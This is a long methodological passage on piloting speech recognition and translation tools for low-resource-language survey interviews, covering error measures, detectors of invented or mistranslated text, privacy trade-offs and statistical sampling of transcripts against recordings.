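Tool B is the better choice, although it makes 480 more errors than tool A. Most of its extra errors are wrong word endings and missing repetitions, which hardly affect the findings. Tool A drops four times as many negations. The main study has fifty times as much audio as the test, so at these rates tool A would drop about 1,200 negations and invent about 450 sentences. It is also much worse on women's speech, which could create a false difference between women and men in the results.

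Real tools also rank differently depending on the measure. On the German interviews, Nvidia's Parakeet had a lower WER than Whisper large-v3-turbo (11.1% against 12.8%) but missed 27% of the number words, twice as many as Whisper. Whisper inserted more passages of five or more words (3.6 per hour against 1.4). Nvidia's Canary had almost the same WER as Parakeet and was better on numbers but worse on negations. The best choice among the three depends on which of these errors matter most to the study.

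One-word answers need their own row because they barely affect WER. Every recogniser in the German test missed 13% to 23% of one-word lines, while those that received only the detected speech missed at most 1% of lines with ten or more words. The Bambara project did not have people correct segments shorter than a second, partly because most were routine phrases that its models transcribed well. That is sensible for training a recogniser, but in a survey such a short segment may contain the whole answer.

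The list of key terms comes from the questionnaire. For the flood team it would include "seed", "committee", local names for crops and the names of aid programmes. The team should also count negations and numbers that a tool adds, because counting only the ones it misses would not reveal these errors.

If errors fall independently, 24 lost negations out of 200 are consistent with a true rate of about 8% to 17%, and six out of 200 with about 1% to 6%, so the pilot can tell the two tools apart. But each of the eight groups has only about 25 negations, and three losses out of 25 are consistent with a rate anywhere from 4% to 30%. Errors also cluster by speaker, which widens these ranges, so the pilot can reveal a large gap between women and men but not small differences among the eight groups.

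For translation, a bilingual reviewer compares each English version with the reference and counts the same kinds of error. In a cascade, teams can trace the source of errors by running the translation model on both the machine transcript and the corrected one. If only the corrected transcript produces a good translation, the errors come from the recogniser. If both translations are bad, a better recogniser won't solve the problem.

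The reviewers should also say which transcripts they would prefer to work with. In the Bambara project, native speakers rated a recogniser with a WER of 39.4% slightly higher than one with a WER of 36.1%. The preferred recogniser was trained on everyday speech, and the other on the cleaner field recordings.

### Cascade or direct translation

The pilot should include at least one system of each kind, because direct translation did better in *NaijaS2ST* but not in every comparison. *Omnilingual ASR* turned its recogniser into a direct translation model, which scored higher than Whisper on an automatic measure in 74 of 81 languages, but the test used only sentences read aloud.

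When a cascade and a direct translation score about the same, the source-language transcript is a good reason to prefer the cascade. The transcript is less useful in a language like Bambara, which many people speak but few read easily. The available checkers may be people who understand the recording and read English, and they can check a direct translation just as well.

### A local model or a commercial service

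A commercial service needs little technical skill and may be more accurate, but the recordings have to leave the team's control. A voice can identify a person even when every name has been removed from the transcript. Schrottenbacher and colleagues replace the names in their German transcripts and share them with other researchers on request, but they withhold the audio. In the flood project, a recording may contain a complaint about a local committee that still decides who gets aid.

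The consent form has to cover the AI tool, because someone who agrees to an interview hasn't necessarily agreed to let a foreign company store the recording. Before uploading even the pilot recordings, the team needs to know where the company keeps the audio and for how long, who can listen to it, and whether the company may use it to train models. If the company's terms don't fit what respondents agreed to, the team can't use the service, even if it scores well in testing.

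An open model can run on the team's own computer. Sayouti and colleagues tried open speech recognisers on Swahili, English and Nigerian Pidgin interviews and report that a standard laptop was enough. They call the accuracy acceptable as a baseline but give no error rates. Analysis can stay local too. *Modular AI-Powered Interviewer with Dynamic Question Generation and Expertise Profiling* (2026) ran its interviewer on a small Llama model for privacy. Recordings kept locally are still exposed if someone steals an unencrypted laptop.

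A local model also stays the same throughout the study, and a team with technical help can train it further. *Omnilingual ASR* did this for eleven languages, using five to ten hours of transcribed speech for each. In one language, the smallest model's CER fell from 44% to 19%. The training took about an hour but used 32 specialised processors, and at the Bambara rate, transcribing the speech would take 150 to 300 hours of work for each language. That may be worthwhile for an organisation that returns to the same region every year, but probably not for one study of 200 interviews.

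### Transcribing afterwards or during the interview

An AI interviewer asks questions in a synthetic voice, transcribes the answer as the person speaks, and uses a language model to choose the next question. Live transcription is harder because the recogniser has to produce text before the speaker has finished. *Mic Drop or Data Flop* cites an average word error rate (WER) of about 10.9% for live systems, compared with about 5% for the best English recognisers.

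If a recogniser makes a mistake after the interview, the recording still contains the right answer, but a mistake during the interview can change the conversation. Suppose the woman says she did not receive seed, and the live transcript drops the "not". The AI interviewer then asks how many sacks she received instead of how she managed without any. A better recogniser can later recover her original answer, but the interview will still lack her account of how she managed.

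Such failures have occurred in English. *AI Telephone Surveying* (Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI interviewer on a panel of US adults. When a respondent answered "liberal" to a question offering "very liberal" and "somewhat liberal", the system recorded "somewhat liberal" without asking which they meant. The developers, who co-wrote the paper, fixed this before a second round. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), a participant reported that the system mistook a cough for an answer. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) asked respondents about technical problems. Of those who spoke their answers, 56% had no trouble giving them and 15% had major problems, while the published counts imply that 79% of those who typed had no trouble.

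The main argument for AI interviewers is that they may persuade more people to answer. Maurya (2026), in *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI*, compared ways of asking women in rural northern India ten questions, some of them about menstruation and contraception. Women who spoke to the most carefully designed AI interviewer answered 89% of the questions on average, against 46% when a volunteer read them from a paper form. But Maurya didn't assign the women at random, and each volunteer handled only one method, so the volunteers may account for some of the difference. Maurya also didn't check whether the answers were accurate, or tell the women that they were talking to a machine. The results may not carry over to other languages, since Hindi has far more training data than most.

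For a low-resource language, recording an interview conducted by a person and transcribing it afterwards is safer than using an AI interviewer. A team that still wants an AI interviewer should test it in whole conversations and count how often a speech recognition error leads to a wrong or missing follow-up question.

### When people should do the transcription

The team should write down its minimum standards before it sees any scores, or it will be tempted to accept whichever tool did best. The flood team might require that a tool lose no more than 5% of negations, and no more than twice as many in interviews with women as in interviews with men. CLEAR Global's 20% can serve as a warning level for WER once the script has dealt with spelling, but a WER below 20% isn't enough to accept a tool.

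People should transcribe the interviews if no tool meets the standards, if confidentiality rules out the tools that do, or if correcting the machine's drafts takes as long as typing from scratch. The pilot should therefore time both correction and typing. An earlier Bambara project needed about 60 hours to transcribe an hour of audio without drafts, roughly twice as long as correction took in the office.

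At 60 hours of work per hour of audio, the flood project's 100 hours of recordings would take 6,000 hours, or about three years for one full-time person. Few aid programmes can pay for that. The team could interview fewer households, or have bilingual staff listen to each recording and write the English directly, noting the exact time of every passage so that others can find it. The second option produces no source-language transcript, and the bilingual staff will also make mistakes, but they can hear whether a speaker said "not" and ask a colleague when a passage is unclear.

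## Automatic warnings of invented or mistranslated text

Even a tool that did well in the pilot will make mistakes in the main study, and the flood team can't listen closely to all 100 hours of recordings. Software can flag suspicious segments for a speaker of the language to review. The simplest automatic checks take a few lines of code, but the most accurate one needs access to the recogniser's internal numbers.

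### Checks on the sound and the text

A voice activity detector can remove silence before transcription and help check the transcript afterwards. If the transcript has words where the detector found no voice, the recogniser probably invented them. This check doesn't catch invented text that replaces real speech, and the detector counts a radio in the next room as a voice. It can also miss a quiet "no", so the team should keep the full recordings and listen to some of what the detector removed.

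Speaking speed is another clue that text may be invented. If the woman takes sixteen seconds to say her forty words, the English version of her answer averages about 13 characters a second. If a recogniser wrote the same amount for a four-second segment, the rate would be 53 characters a second, which is faster than anyone talks. But an invented "thank you" in ten seconds of silence averages only about one character a second, so it triggers no warning.

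A script can also look for loops. Zolkepli looks for six or more copies of the same word or word-piece in a row. With one Malay version of Whisper, about 1% of clips had such a run, but leaving them out cut the word error rate (WER) on Malaysian speech from 60.7% to 33.9%. The limit has to suit the language, because some languages double words as part of their grammar, as in *anak-anak*, the Malay for "children".

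Lists of commonly invented phrases work best on audio that is already known to be silent. On clips where a detector found no voice, 54% of Whisper large-v3's transcripts exactly matched a phrase on Zolkepli's list. On clips with speech, about a fifth of the output also matched, but the speakers may have said some of those phrases. The team should therefore flag matches rather than delete them automatically.

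The list of 40,891 phrases is also less complete than its size suggests. Only 3,882 of them, spread over 85 languages, had appeared more than once. A team can make its own list by running the recogniser on silent stretches of its own recordings and noting any text it produces.

### The recogniser's own confidence

As Whisper transcribes, it calculates the average probability of its words, the probability that the segment contains no speech, and how far the text can be compressed (repetitive text compresses well). If these values fall outside set thresholds, it tries again with different settings. Some software omits this safeguard. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a program for running models on servers, has no settings for any of the three thresholds.

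*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that Whisper can give fluent text a high probability when the audio is silent, so an invented sentence can look reliable even with the safeguard on.

Confidence is more useful for some other models. Waldendorf and colleagues tested perplexity, which rises as a model's confidence in its words falls, on Qwen-2-Audio's transcripts of phone calls. It caught 83% of the segments automatically labelled as hallucinations, and 45% of its warnings were correct. On parliamentary speeches it caught only about half. The team attributes this difference to noisy conversation lowering the model's confidence. The labels may count bad mishearings as hallucinations, so low confidence is probably best treated as a sign of difficult audio.

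### Comparing recognisers

Comparing two recognisers' transcripts of the same audio is a good way to find difficult passages, and Barański and colleagues chose the segments for HALAS this way. It works particularly well for loops, because different models tend to loop in different places. On clips where Whisper large-v3 had looped, the turbo version looped only 17% of the time. In a low-resource language, though, two recognisers may disagree in almost every segment because both make so many ordinary mistakes.

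Two recognisers can agree and both be wrong. The seven recognisers in HALAS shared thirteen invented words and phrases, including "yeah". On average, a recogniser's ten most common inventions made up 55% of everything it invented. Suppose the interviewer asks whether the committee gave seed, the woman says nothing, and both recognisers write "yeah". Counting that agreement as confirmation would record her silence as a yes.

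If the team compares recognisers, it should use ones from different developers. In HALAS, the inventions of three OpenAI models were very similar to one another, while those of Nvidia's Parakeet were the least like the rest.

### How well the signals work

*From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of detector on the Whisper large-v3 transcripts in HALAS, in which human listeners had marked the invented text. It reports F1, which combines recall (the share of inventions a detector flags) with precision (the share of its flags that are correct). The table gives the results obtained without a reference transcript.

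| Detector | What it uses | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper's own confidence | The three values described above | 23.6% |
| Language model (Gemini 3.0 Flash) | The wording of the transcript | 32.8% |
| Text features combined | Speaking speed, repetition, common phrases and others | 37.7% |
| Internal states | Numbers from inside Whisper's decoder | 62.1% |

The published results imply that about 15% of the test segments contained invented text. A detector that flagged every segment would therefore have 100% recall, 15% precision and an F1 of about 26%. Using Whisper's own confidence to detect invented text gave a slightly lower F1.

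The separate text features were also weak predictors of invented text. Jasiński and colleagues measured how often each one ranked a segment with invented text above a segment without it, where guessing would give 50%. Characters per second reached 68%, the list of common phrases 54% and repetition 50%. Repetition could rarely help, since only 18 of the 3,611 Whisper transcripts in HALAS contained loops. A script for finding loops is still worth running, because it takes almost no effort.

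The language model had scored 58.7% when it could compare the transcript with a reference. Without one, it could only judge whether the wording looked suspicious, and invented text is often short and ordinary. Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Speech*, found a similar problem with altered news stories in English, Russian and Kazakh. They asked five models whether a story contained altered facts, without giving them any examples or the original story. Only one model beat the strategy of always giving the more common answer.

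The internal-state detector uses the lists of numbers that the 32 layers of Whisper's decoder produce as it writes each word. Jasiński and colleagues trained a small neural network on these numbers to detect invented text, using segments that people had labelled, and tested it on other segments. Numbers from the middle layers separated invented from genuine text better than those from the earliest and latest layers. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, found that the encoder, which processes the sound, also contains information that can help detect inventions. They tested this on audio without speech, which is an easier case.

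The detector caught 75% of inventions in segments longer than eight seconds, which is encouraging for a project with ten-second segments. Single invented words are harder to catch, and almost all the inventions that every method missed were short words such as "was" and "the".

Jasiński and colleagues got their best result, an F1 of 68.3%, by combining the model's internal states with text features. But some of those features compare the transcript with a human reference, and if the flood team had a reference for every segment, it wouldn't need a detector. A detector that uses only internal states still requires someone who can program and an open model, because commercial transcription services don't normally give customers access to a model's internal states.

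### What the best detector would flag

A detector's precision depends on how common invented text is, so the published figure can't be applied directly to the flood project. The false-alarm rate, the share of clean segments that the detector wrongly flags, is more useful. Jasiński and colleagues don't report it, but their other results imply it.

On the test segments, the internal-state detector had an accuracy of 87.7%, a precision of 58.1% and a recall of 66.7%. Let $\pi$ be the share of test segments with invented text. The detector misses $0.333\pi$ and correctly flags $0.667\pi$. With a precision of 58.1%, there are 0.419 false flags for every 0.581 correct ones, so the share of false flags is

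$$0.667\pi \times \frac{0.419}{0.581} \approx 0.481\pi$$

The misses and the false flags together make up the 12.3% of segments that the detector got wrong:

$$0.333\pi + 0.481\pi = 0.123, \quad \text{so} \quad \pi \approx 0.151$$

Dividing the false flags by the clean segments gives the false-alarm rate:

$$\frac{0.481 \times 0.151}{1 - 0.151} \approx 0.0856$$

Now suppose that 1% of the flood project's 36,000 segments contain invented text. That makes 360 segments with inventions and 35,640 without.

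| Result | Calculation | Segments |
|---|---|---|
| Inventions found | 0.667 × 360 | 240 |
| Inventions missed | 360 − 240 | 120 |
| False alarms | 0.0856 × 35,640 | about 3,050 |
| All warnings | 240 + 3,050 | about 3,290 |

The flagged segments add up to about nine hours of audio, and only 7% of the warnings are real, compared with 58% in the test. The detector is just as good as it was in the test, but inventions are much rarer here. Using it would still save a lot of work, because the flagged segments contain 240 inventions, while nine hours of randomly chosen audio would contain only about 33. The 120 inventions the detector missed would stay in the data unless another check found them.

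These figures come from English business calls and are imprecise even for English. The test set contained only about 110 inventions, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 75%. The false-alarm rate could also change greatly with different recordings. Waldendorf and colleagues trained detectors for Qwen-2-Audio on parliamentary speeches in four languages and tested them on English phone calls. The detectors flagged 67% to 79% of the segments, although only about 21% counted as hallucinations.

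Those detectors' ranking of the segments was much more reliable than their cut-off between "flagged" and "not flagged". The flood team should therefore sort its segments by score and check them from the top for as long as its budget allows.

### Detectors in other languages

*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detectors get worse in the languages where models make more mistakes. The researchers asked four language models factual questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, and had detectors sort right answers from wrong ones. On questions about capitals, the models' accuracy was on average 66% lower in Urdu than in English. A detector that reads the model's internal state, trained on Urdu answers, did only 11% worse than its English counterpart.

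Training only on English gave much worse results. On the same questions, one detector trained this way scored 80 in English but only about 52 in Urdu, and guessing would score 50. When the team trained it on all five languages together, it scored 67 in Urdu, close to the 70 it reached with Urdu training alone.

These results come from written questions with one correct answer, so they may not apply to speech. But they suggest that a detector trained on HALAS could be almost useless in the flood team's language, and that training it on examples in that language might fix the problem. Getting enough examples of inventions would be hard. Datta and colleagues trained on about 2,000 answers per language for each type of question, and many of the answers in the weaker languages were wrong. But if 1% of the flood team's segments contain inventions, only about 20 in a random sample of 2,000 would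 have any.

### Scoring a translation without a reference

Another simple check, for translations, is to compare the length of each English segment with that of its source transcript and look at those far from the usual ratio. Maltais and colleagues found that a cascade's translations stayed close to the length of the reference translations, while those from audio language models were often more than twice as long. Gemini's 31 words about golf in St Andrews, for a sentence whose reference translation has seven, would stand out. This check is unlikely to catch a missing "not", which would hardly change the length.

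Quality estimation is a more ambitious approach, in which a model reads the source sentence and its translation and predicts the score a bilingual person would give. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SSA-COMET*, built such a model for African languages. They trained it on most of a set of more than 63,000 ratings, in which bilingual speakers scored machine translations of news sentences from 0 to 100 in 13 language pairs. The researchers also tested large language models, giving each five rated examples in the prompt.

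The table shows how closely the automatic scores followed the human ratings when no reference translation was available. A correlation of 1 means that the scores and ratings ranked the translations in the same order, and 0 means that the two rankings were unrelated. The last column gives the correlation between two human raters.

| Language | SSA-COMET | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
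| Kikuyu | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Yorùbá | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Hausa | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Emakhuwa | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.58 |

In Yorùbá and Hausa, the automatic scores agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Correlations of this size are good enough for deciding which translations to check first, but not for accepting or rejecting a single sentence. SSA-COMET did badly on Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, probably because its underlying language model had no Emakhuwa in its training text. The flood team should find out whether the training text included its own language before relying on such a score. Li and colleagues tested translation from English, French and Portuguese into African languages, while interview translations go the other way.

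A quality score can also miss an obvious failure. When Maltais and colleagues used SeamlessM4T without extra training to translate English speech into Igbo and Yorùbá, it left a considerable part of the output in English. SSA-COMET, this time used with a reference translation, still scored the output at 53.1 for Igbo and 55.4 for Yorùbá, about the same as the 52.6 and 58.0 for a cascade that did translate the speech. ChrF++, a simpler measure that counts matching sequences of letters, gave SeamlessM4T only about half the cascade's score in both languages.

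The likely reason is that SSA-COMET compares meanings across languages, and an untranslated sentence has exactly the same meaning as its source. A language-identification program would catch untranslated sentences, so the team should run one on every translation before calculating quality scores.

### Similarity and confident errors

Obeysekara and Jayatilleke compared three warning signals for translation from Sinhala into English, the same direction as in the flood project. The first was the translation model's own probability for its output. The second came from LaBSE, a program that turns sentences in many languages into lists of numbers that are similar when the sentences have similar meanings. The third was a detector they trained to mark individual English words that the Sinhala didn't support.

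To train the detector, the researchers added errors to correct English translations. They changed names or numbers, replaced words with their opposites, swapped who did what to whom, or had a model rewrite the sentence loosely. On sentences not used in training, the detector ranked a corrupted translation as more likely to contain an error than a correct one 97% of the time, compared with 88% for each of the other two signals. Its F1 score for single words was 84%.

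Real translations are a harder test, and nobody has checked the detector's warnings on them. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke ran it on 1,485 sentences translated by each of eight systems. It flagged between 51 and 433 translations per system. Between 22 and 97 of these had normal confidence and high similarity, so the other two signals would have missed them. Some of the warnings were surely false, because the detector flagged 4.5% of correct translations in the artificial test. At that rate, it would flag about 67 of 1,485 perfect translations, so all 51 warnings for the best system could be false alarms.

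Some of these false alarms come from harmless paraphrases, such as "said" where the training translation had "stated". Others come from subjects that the translation has to add because the Sinhala leaves them out. In the flood interview, such a detector might flag a correct "We planted late" as readily as a wrong "They planted late".

Missing words are a bigger problem for the flood team. The training labels marked added or changed words, but an omitted word leaves nothing in the English to mark. The detector could therefore fail to flag "the committee did give us seed" as a translation of a sentence that contains "not".

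### Language models that compare source and translation

A language model can judge a translation better when it also has the source text. Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso (2026), in *From Outliers to Errors*, tested this on passages from the Pali Canon, the scriptures of Theravada Buddhism. Four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, translated 1,700 passages into English. The team then used a similarity program much like LaBSE to measure how far each translation was from three published human translations.

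Three other language models judged the 1,203 translations that were furthest from the human versions and found most of them acceptable. Among the mildest outliers, they judged 80% to be valid alternatives and 8% to be major errors. Among the most extreme, they judged 52% to be major errors. Similarity to the human version is therefore a reasonable way to decide which translations to check first, but it does not reliably identify errors.

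One author also judged 300 translations by hand. By majority vote, the three models found ten of the fifteen major errors in this set, and ten of their fifteen warnings of a major error were correct. In one of these errors, the daughters of the demon Māra promise to capture the Buddha for their father, but the translation has them capturing Māra. The models found only about half of all errors, mostly because they accepted small mistakes as valid variations.

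The judges were given the three human translations, which the flood team wouldn't have, and they may be much weaker in the team's interview language. The team could test a similar panel on the pilot interviews, which already have human translations, by withholding those translations and counting how many of the known errors the panel finds.

All of these comparisons need a source text, and direct speech translation may not provide one. Waldendorf and colleagues instead tried to detect bad direct translations using signals from inside the model. Detectors trained on transcription flagged 84% to 90% of the translations, although the researchers had labelled only the worst 5% as hallucinations. Detectors trained on translation raised far fewer false alarms but found only 18% of the bad translations from Qwen-2-Audio and 28% from Voxtral. If the flood team chooses direct translation, it can still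 check for silence, odd lengths and the wrong language, but it will need bilingual listeners to find most of the other errors.

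## Checking a sample of transcripts against the recordings

Automatic warnings help a team decide where to listen, but they can't establish what the woman said. A second recogniser may drop the same "not", a translation score compares the English only with the transcript, and someone reading the transcript in her language will find nothing odd in "the committee did give us seed". Someone who speaks the language has to listen to the ten seconds of audio. Few teams can do this for 36,000 segments, so they check a sample.

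### Drawing the segments

To estimate how often the transcripts are wrong, the team needs a random sample of segments from the full recordings, which a script can draw from a numbered list. If the script draws from lines of transcript instead, it will never pick a stretch that the recogniser skipped or the voice activity detector removed, so the estimate will not count those omissions. Sampling the first few minutes of each interview is easier but misleading, because people mostly exchange greetings and answer simple questions then.

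The team also has to decide beforehand what counts as an error. At the woman's speaking speed, a ten-second segment holds about 25 words. With a word error rate (WER) of 18%, the average segment has four or five wrong words, so almost no segment would pass a test that allowed no errors. It is more useful to count only serious errors, meaning those that change what a reader would think the respondent said, such as invented text, a missing "not", a wrong number or a wrong speaker.

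Separately, the listener checks the segments that software flagged and the passages where a mistake would do the most harm, such as one-word answers and statements behind the main findings. The team should leave these results out when it calculates the error rate, because flagged segments contain far more errors than the rest. Correcting the flagged segments isn't enough, because even the best detector misses some invented text.

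For one or two headline figures, the listener can check every answer instead of a sample. If the report's main finding is the number of households that received no seed, the listener can play the answer about seed in all 200 interviews. At ten seconds per answer, that is about 33 minutes of audio.

### Listening before reading

People tend to hear what they have just read. Forensic researchers have studied this because police give juries transcripts of indistinct covert recordings. Experiments with a recording from a murder trial showed that the police transcript was inaccurate but strongly influenced what listeners heard. In *‘Assisting’ listeners to hear words that aren’t there*, Fraser (2018) later used the same recording with a made-up phrase, and listeners could "hear" that too.

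The University of Melbourne's *Forensic audio in context* describes an experiment with film audio that contained no real speakers. When about 150 people listened without help, only ten formed an opinion about the words, and no two of those who wrote words down wrote the same ones. Phrases suggested by the researcher then strongly affected what people heard. Fraser and Kinoshita (2021), in *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, found that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy because listeners don't notice this influence, so asking them how sure they are doesn't solve the problem.

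Most interview recordings are much clearer than these, and the effect is probably weak where the speech is easy to hear. But Harrington and colleagues found that speech recognisers guess where the sound is poor, and a listener who reads the guess before listening might well confirm it.

The listener should start with the audio alone, including a few seconds on either side of the segment for context, and should not know whether software flagged it. The listener writes down the words in the original language, marks any that are unclear, and only then opens the machine's transcript and notes the differences. If the listener changes their mind after a second playing, the first version stays on file.

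Correcting a draft is usually faster than writing from scratch, as it was in Bambara, but a poor draft saves little time. In *What shall we do with an hour of data?* (2021), a fast typist worked through 50 clips with a machine draft and 50 without, at the same speed of 6.7 characters a second. A trained non-native speaker who corrected drafts from the same system reduced the share of wrong characters only from 27% to 17%.

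Listeners also make mistakes. In *Transcribing Against Time* (2017), twelve people each had twenty minutes to correct machine transcripts. The share of changes that improved the transcript ranged from 29% for the least careful person to 85% for the most careful. So when the first listener reports a serious error, a second listener should transcribe the same segment without seeing the machine transcript or the first listener's version. If the two listeners agree, the team counts the error. If they don't, a third person can decide, or the team can record the segment as unclear and report the number of unclear segments.

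The second listener should also receive some segments that nobody disputes, mixed in with the others. The team then learns how often its listeners differ on ordinary speech, and the second listener can't assume that every segment contains a mistake.

### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose the listener checks $n$ random segments and finds no serious errors. If a share $p$ of all segments is faulty and errors fall independently, the chance of a clean sample is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which a clean sample would occur only one time in twenty:

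$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the exact formula for small medical trials, where doctors might otherwise conclude that a treatment is harmless because none of a few patients fell ill. The approximation $3/n$ works well when $n$ is above about 30. The table applies it to the flood project.

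| Segments checked, none faulty | Length of audio | 95% upper limit | Faulty segments still possible among 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 minutes | 5% | 1,800 |
| 300 | 50 minutes | 1% | 360 |
| 1,800 | 5 hours | 0.17% | 60 |

Finding no faults in a sample of 60 segments proves little. If 1% of the project's segments were faulty, a sample of that size would still include none of them 55% of the time.

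The listener will usually find some errors. If 6 of the 300 segments contain serious errors, the estimated rate is 2%, or 720 segments in the whole project. The 95% range runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%, or 270 to 1,550 segments. That is precise enough to show whether serious errors are rare or common, and the same sample can later help to correct the findings.

### Why segments from one interview count for less

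These calculations assume that segments are independent, but segments from one interview share a speaker, a room and a phone. If a recogniser can't process one man's accent accurately, it will make mistakes throughout his interview, and checking ten error-free segments from his neighbour's interview won't reveal them.

Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, compared two recognisers on 235 conversations and on a collection of recorded meetings. They calculated the uncertainty in the difference between the recognisers' WERs in two ways, either treating every utterance as independent or keeping together the utterances from one conversation, or from one speaker in a meeting. Keeping them together made the 95% range about 1.5 times as wide for the conversations and twice as wide for the meetings. Since the range narrows with the square root of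 the sample size, doubling its width is equivalent to losing three-quarters of the data.

The same paper also tests the two calculations on simulated errors, where the true answer is known. Each group had thirty utterances, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between utterances in the same group. The calculation that ignored the grouping gave ranges that should have contained the true answer 95% of the time but did so only 69% of the time.

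A simple formula, used in *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* for students taught in the same group, gives the size of the loss. With $m$ segments from each interview and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the team has to divide its sample size by the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho\,(m - 1)$$

The next table assumes a correlation of 0.1 and 300 segments with no serious error.

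| Where the 300 segments come from | Design effect | Equivalent independent segments | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 interviews, 30 from each | 3.9 | 77 | 3.9% |
| 50 interviews, 6 from each | 1.5 | 200 | 1.5% |
| 150 interviews, 2 from each | 1.1 | 273 | 1.1% |

The listener hears the same 50 minutes of audio in every row, so the team gains a great deal by spreading the sample over more interviews. The sample should also be spread over interviewers, since one of them may always put the phone in the wrong place.

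Nobody will know in advance how strongly errors correlate within an interview, and the correlation probably differs between kinds of error. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* (Littenberg and MacLean, 2006) reports correlations between patients of the same medical practice that ranged from zero to 0.288 across 112 characteristics. An invented "thank you" may turn up in almost any interview. But if the recogniser mistakes the language of a whole interview, every segment is faulty and the correlation is close to 1, so checking a second segment from that interview adds nothing to the first.

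### A sample for each language and group

An overall error rate can hide a high rate in a small group. If a fifth of the interviews are in a dialect where 5% of segments are faulty, and the rest have no errors, the overall rate is only 1%. A random sample of 300 segments would contain about 60 in that dialect. Even if all 60 were clean, the upper limit on the dialect's error rate would be 5%, however many of the other 240 were clean. Drug regulators face the same problem with side effects, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the $3/n$ rule can give separate limits for age groups and for each sex.

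If the flood team checks 5% of its audio, it will have 1,800 segments, or 225 for each of the eight groups it wants to compare. If it finds no errors in a group's segments and the segments are independent, the upper limit on that group's error rate is 1.3%. But with 25 interviews in each group, nine segments would come from each interview. If the correlation between segments from the same interview is 0.1, the 225 segments give only as much information as 125 independent ones, and the limit rises to 2.4%.

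If the groups differ in size, the team has to weight each group's error rate by its share of the interviews before combining the rates. In the dialect example, taking equal samples from both dialects and averaging their error rates without weighting would give an overall rate of 2.5% instead of 1%.

### Answers that respondents never gave

Listening to recordings can also expose people's errors. In March and April 2019, interviewers in Borno, a state in northeast Nigeria, surveyed displaced people and returning refugees in Hausa and Kanuri, entering the answers on a form during the interview. The survey team recorded 96 of the interviews. The language charity Translators without Borders transcribed 15% of the recordings (about 14) and translated them into English. The team then compared the translations with the forms.

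Translators without Borders' *When words fail* (2019) prints part of an interview. The interviewer asked when the respondent wanted to go home, and the respondent answered, "At any time when the peace reigns." The answer on the form was "Within the next month". The form also listed food insecurity and the cost of the journey as the main obstacles to going back, although the respondent had mentioned neither.

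In other recordings, interviewers guessed the most likely answer without properly asking the question, picked an option at random when a reply was unclear, or skipped questions and filled in answers anyway. One interviewer cut a 120-word consent script to a single sentence. Many people in the queue believed that taking part would bring aid, and the script was meant to make clear that it would not.

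Sydney and Onwuemele (2019) acknowledged "significant discrepancies" between transcripts and survey data in the survey's report, *Once the road is safe*, published that August. They had 345 interviews and checked the findings against other assessments and with local experts where they could. Neither publication gives the share of answers that were wrong. The interviews without a recording may well have been worse, because Translators without Borders found that interviewers were less likely to skip questions when they knew they were being recorded.

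No AI model took part in any of this. If the flood team's interviewers also fill in a form, either the form or the AI transcript could be wrong where the two differ, so the forms need checking against the recordings too.

Transcripts and translations made by people also need checking against the recordings. In *Transcription and Translation for Qualitative Research*, Sharma describes a University of Oxford project that paid a company in India to transcribe and translate interviews. Sharma, who speaks Hindi, found that the company had paraphrased the interviews instead of translating them word for word, and had often got a Hindi dialect completely wrong. Correcting 16 files took nearly six months. Sharma then switched to Google's AI tools, which produced what Sharma considers high-quality transcripts within hours, and used Gemini to merge the company's version with the new one. Sharma gives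 no error rates, and merging two texts can't show which one matches the recording.

### What the listening costs

In Hausa and Kanuri, an hour of audio often took about eight hours to transcribe and another eight to translate. At that rate, the flood project's 100 hours of recordings would take one full-time person 1,600 hours, or about ten months. A 5% sample, or five hours of audio, would take 80 hours, or two weeks.

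| What the team checks | Audio | Work at 16 hours per hour of audio |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 hours | 1,600 hours |
| A 5% sample | 5 hours | 80 hours |
| 300 random segments | 50 minutes | about 13 hours |
| The answer about seed in every interview | 33 minutes | about 9 hours |

The work could take much longer in a language that people rarely write. One Bambara project needed 60 hours to transcribe an hour of audio without drafts. At that rate, the 5% sample would take 300 hours, not counting translation. Finding each segment and its context adds some time, and so does the second listener.

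A small project whose researchers speak the interview languages can check every transcript. For *From Access to Realized Affordances* (2026), Li, Xie and colleagues interviewed 42 students in China, Japan and Mongolia about their use of AI. Researchers compared every transcript with its recording, about 43 hours of audio in all, and corrected the mistakes. Bilingual team members then translated the transcripts and went back to the original wording where the interpretation depended on a particular term. The paper doesn't report the number of corrections, which would have helped other teams judge whether checking a sample would have been enough.

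The timing of the check matters as well as its size. Translators without Borders recommends translating a handful of recordings during the pilot, while there is still time to retrain interviewers or change the questions. The flood team could then keep checking a few segments from each week's interviews, so that it would find out within days if a software update made the transcripts worse or an interviewer started skipping the consent script.

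### Four recordings and every quotation

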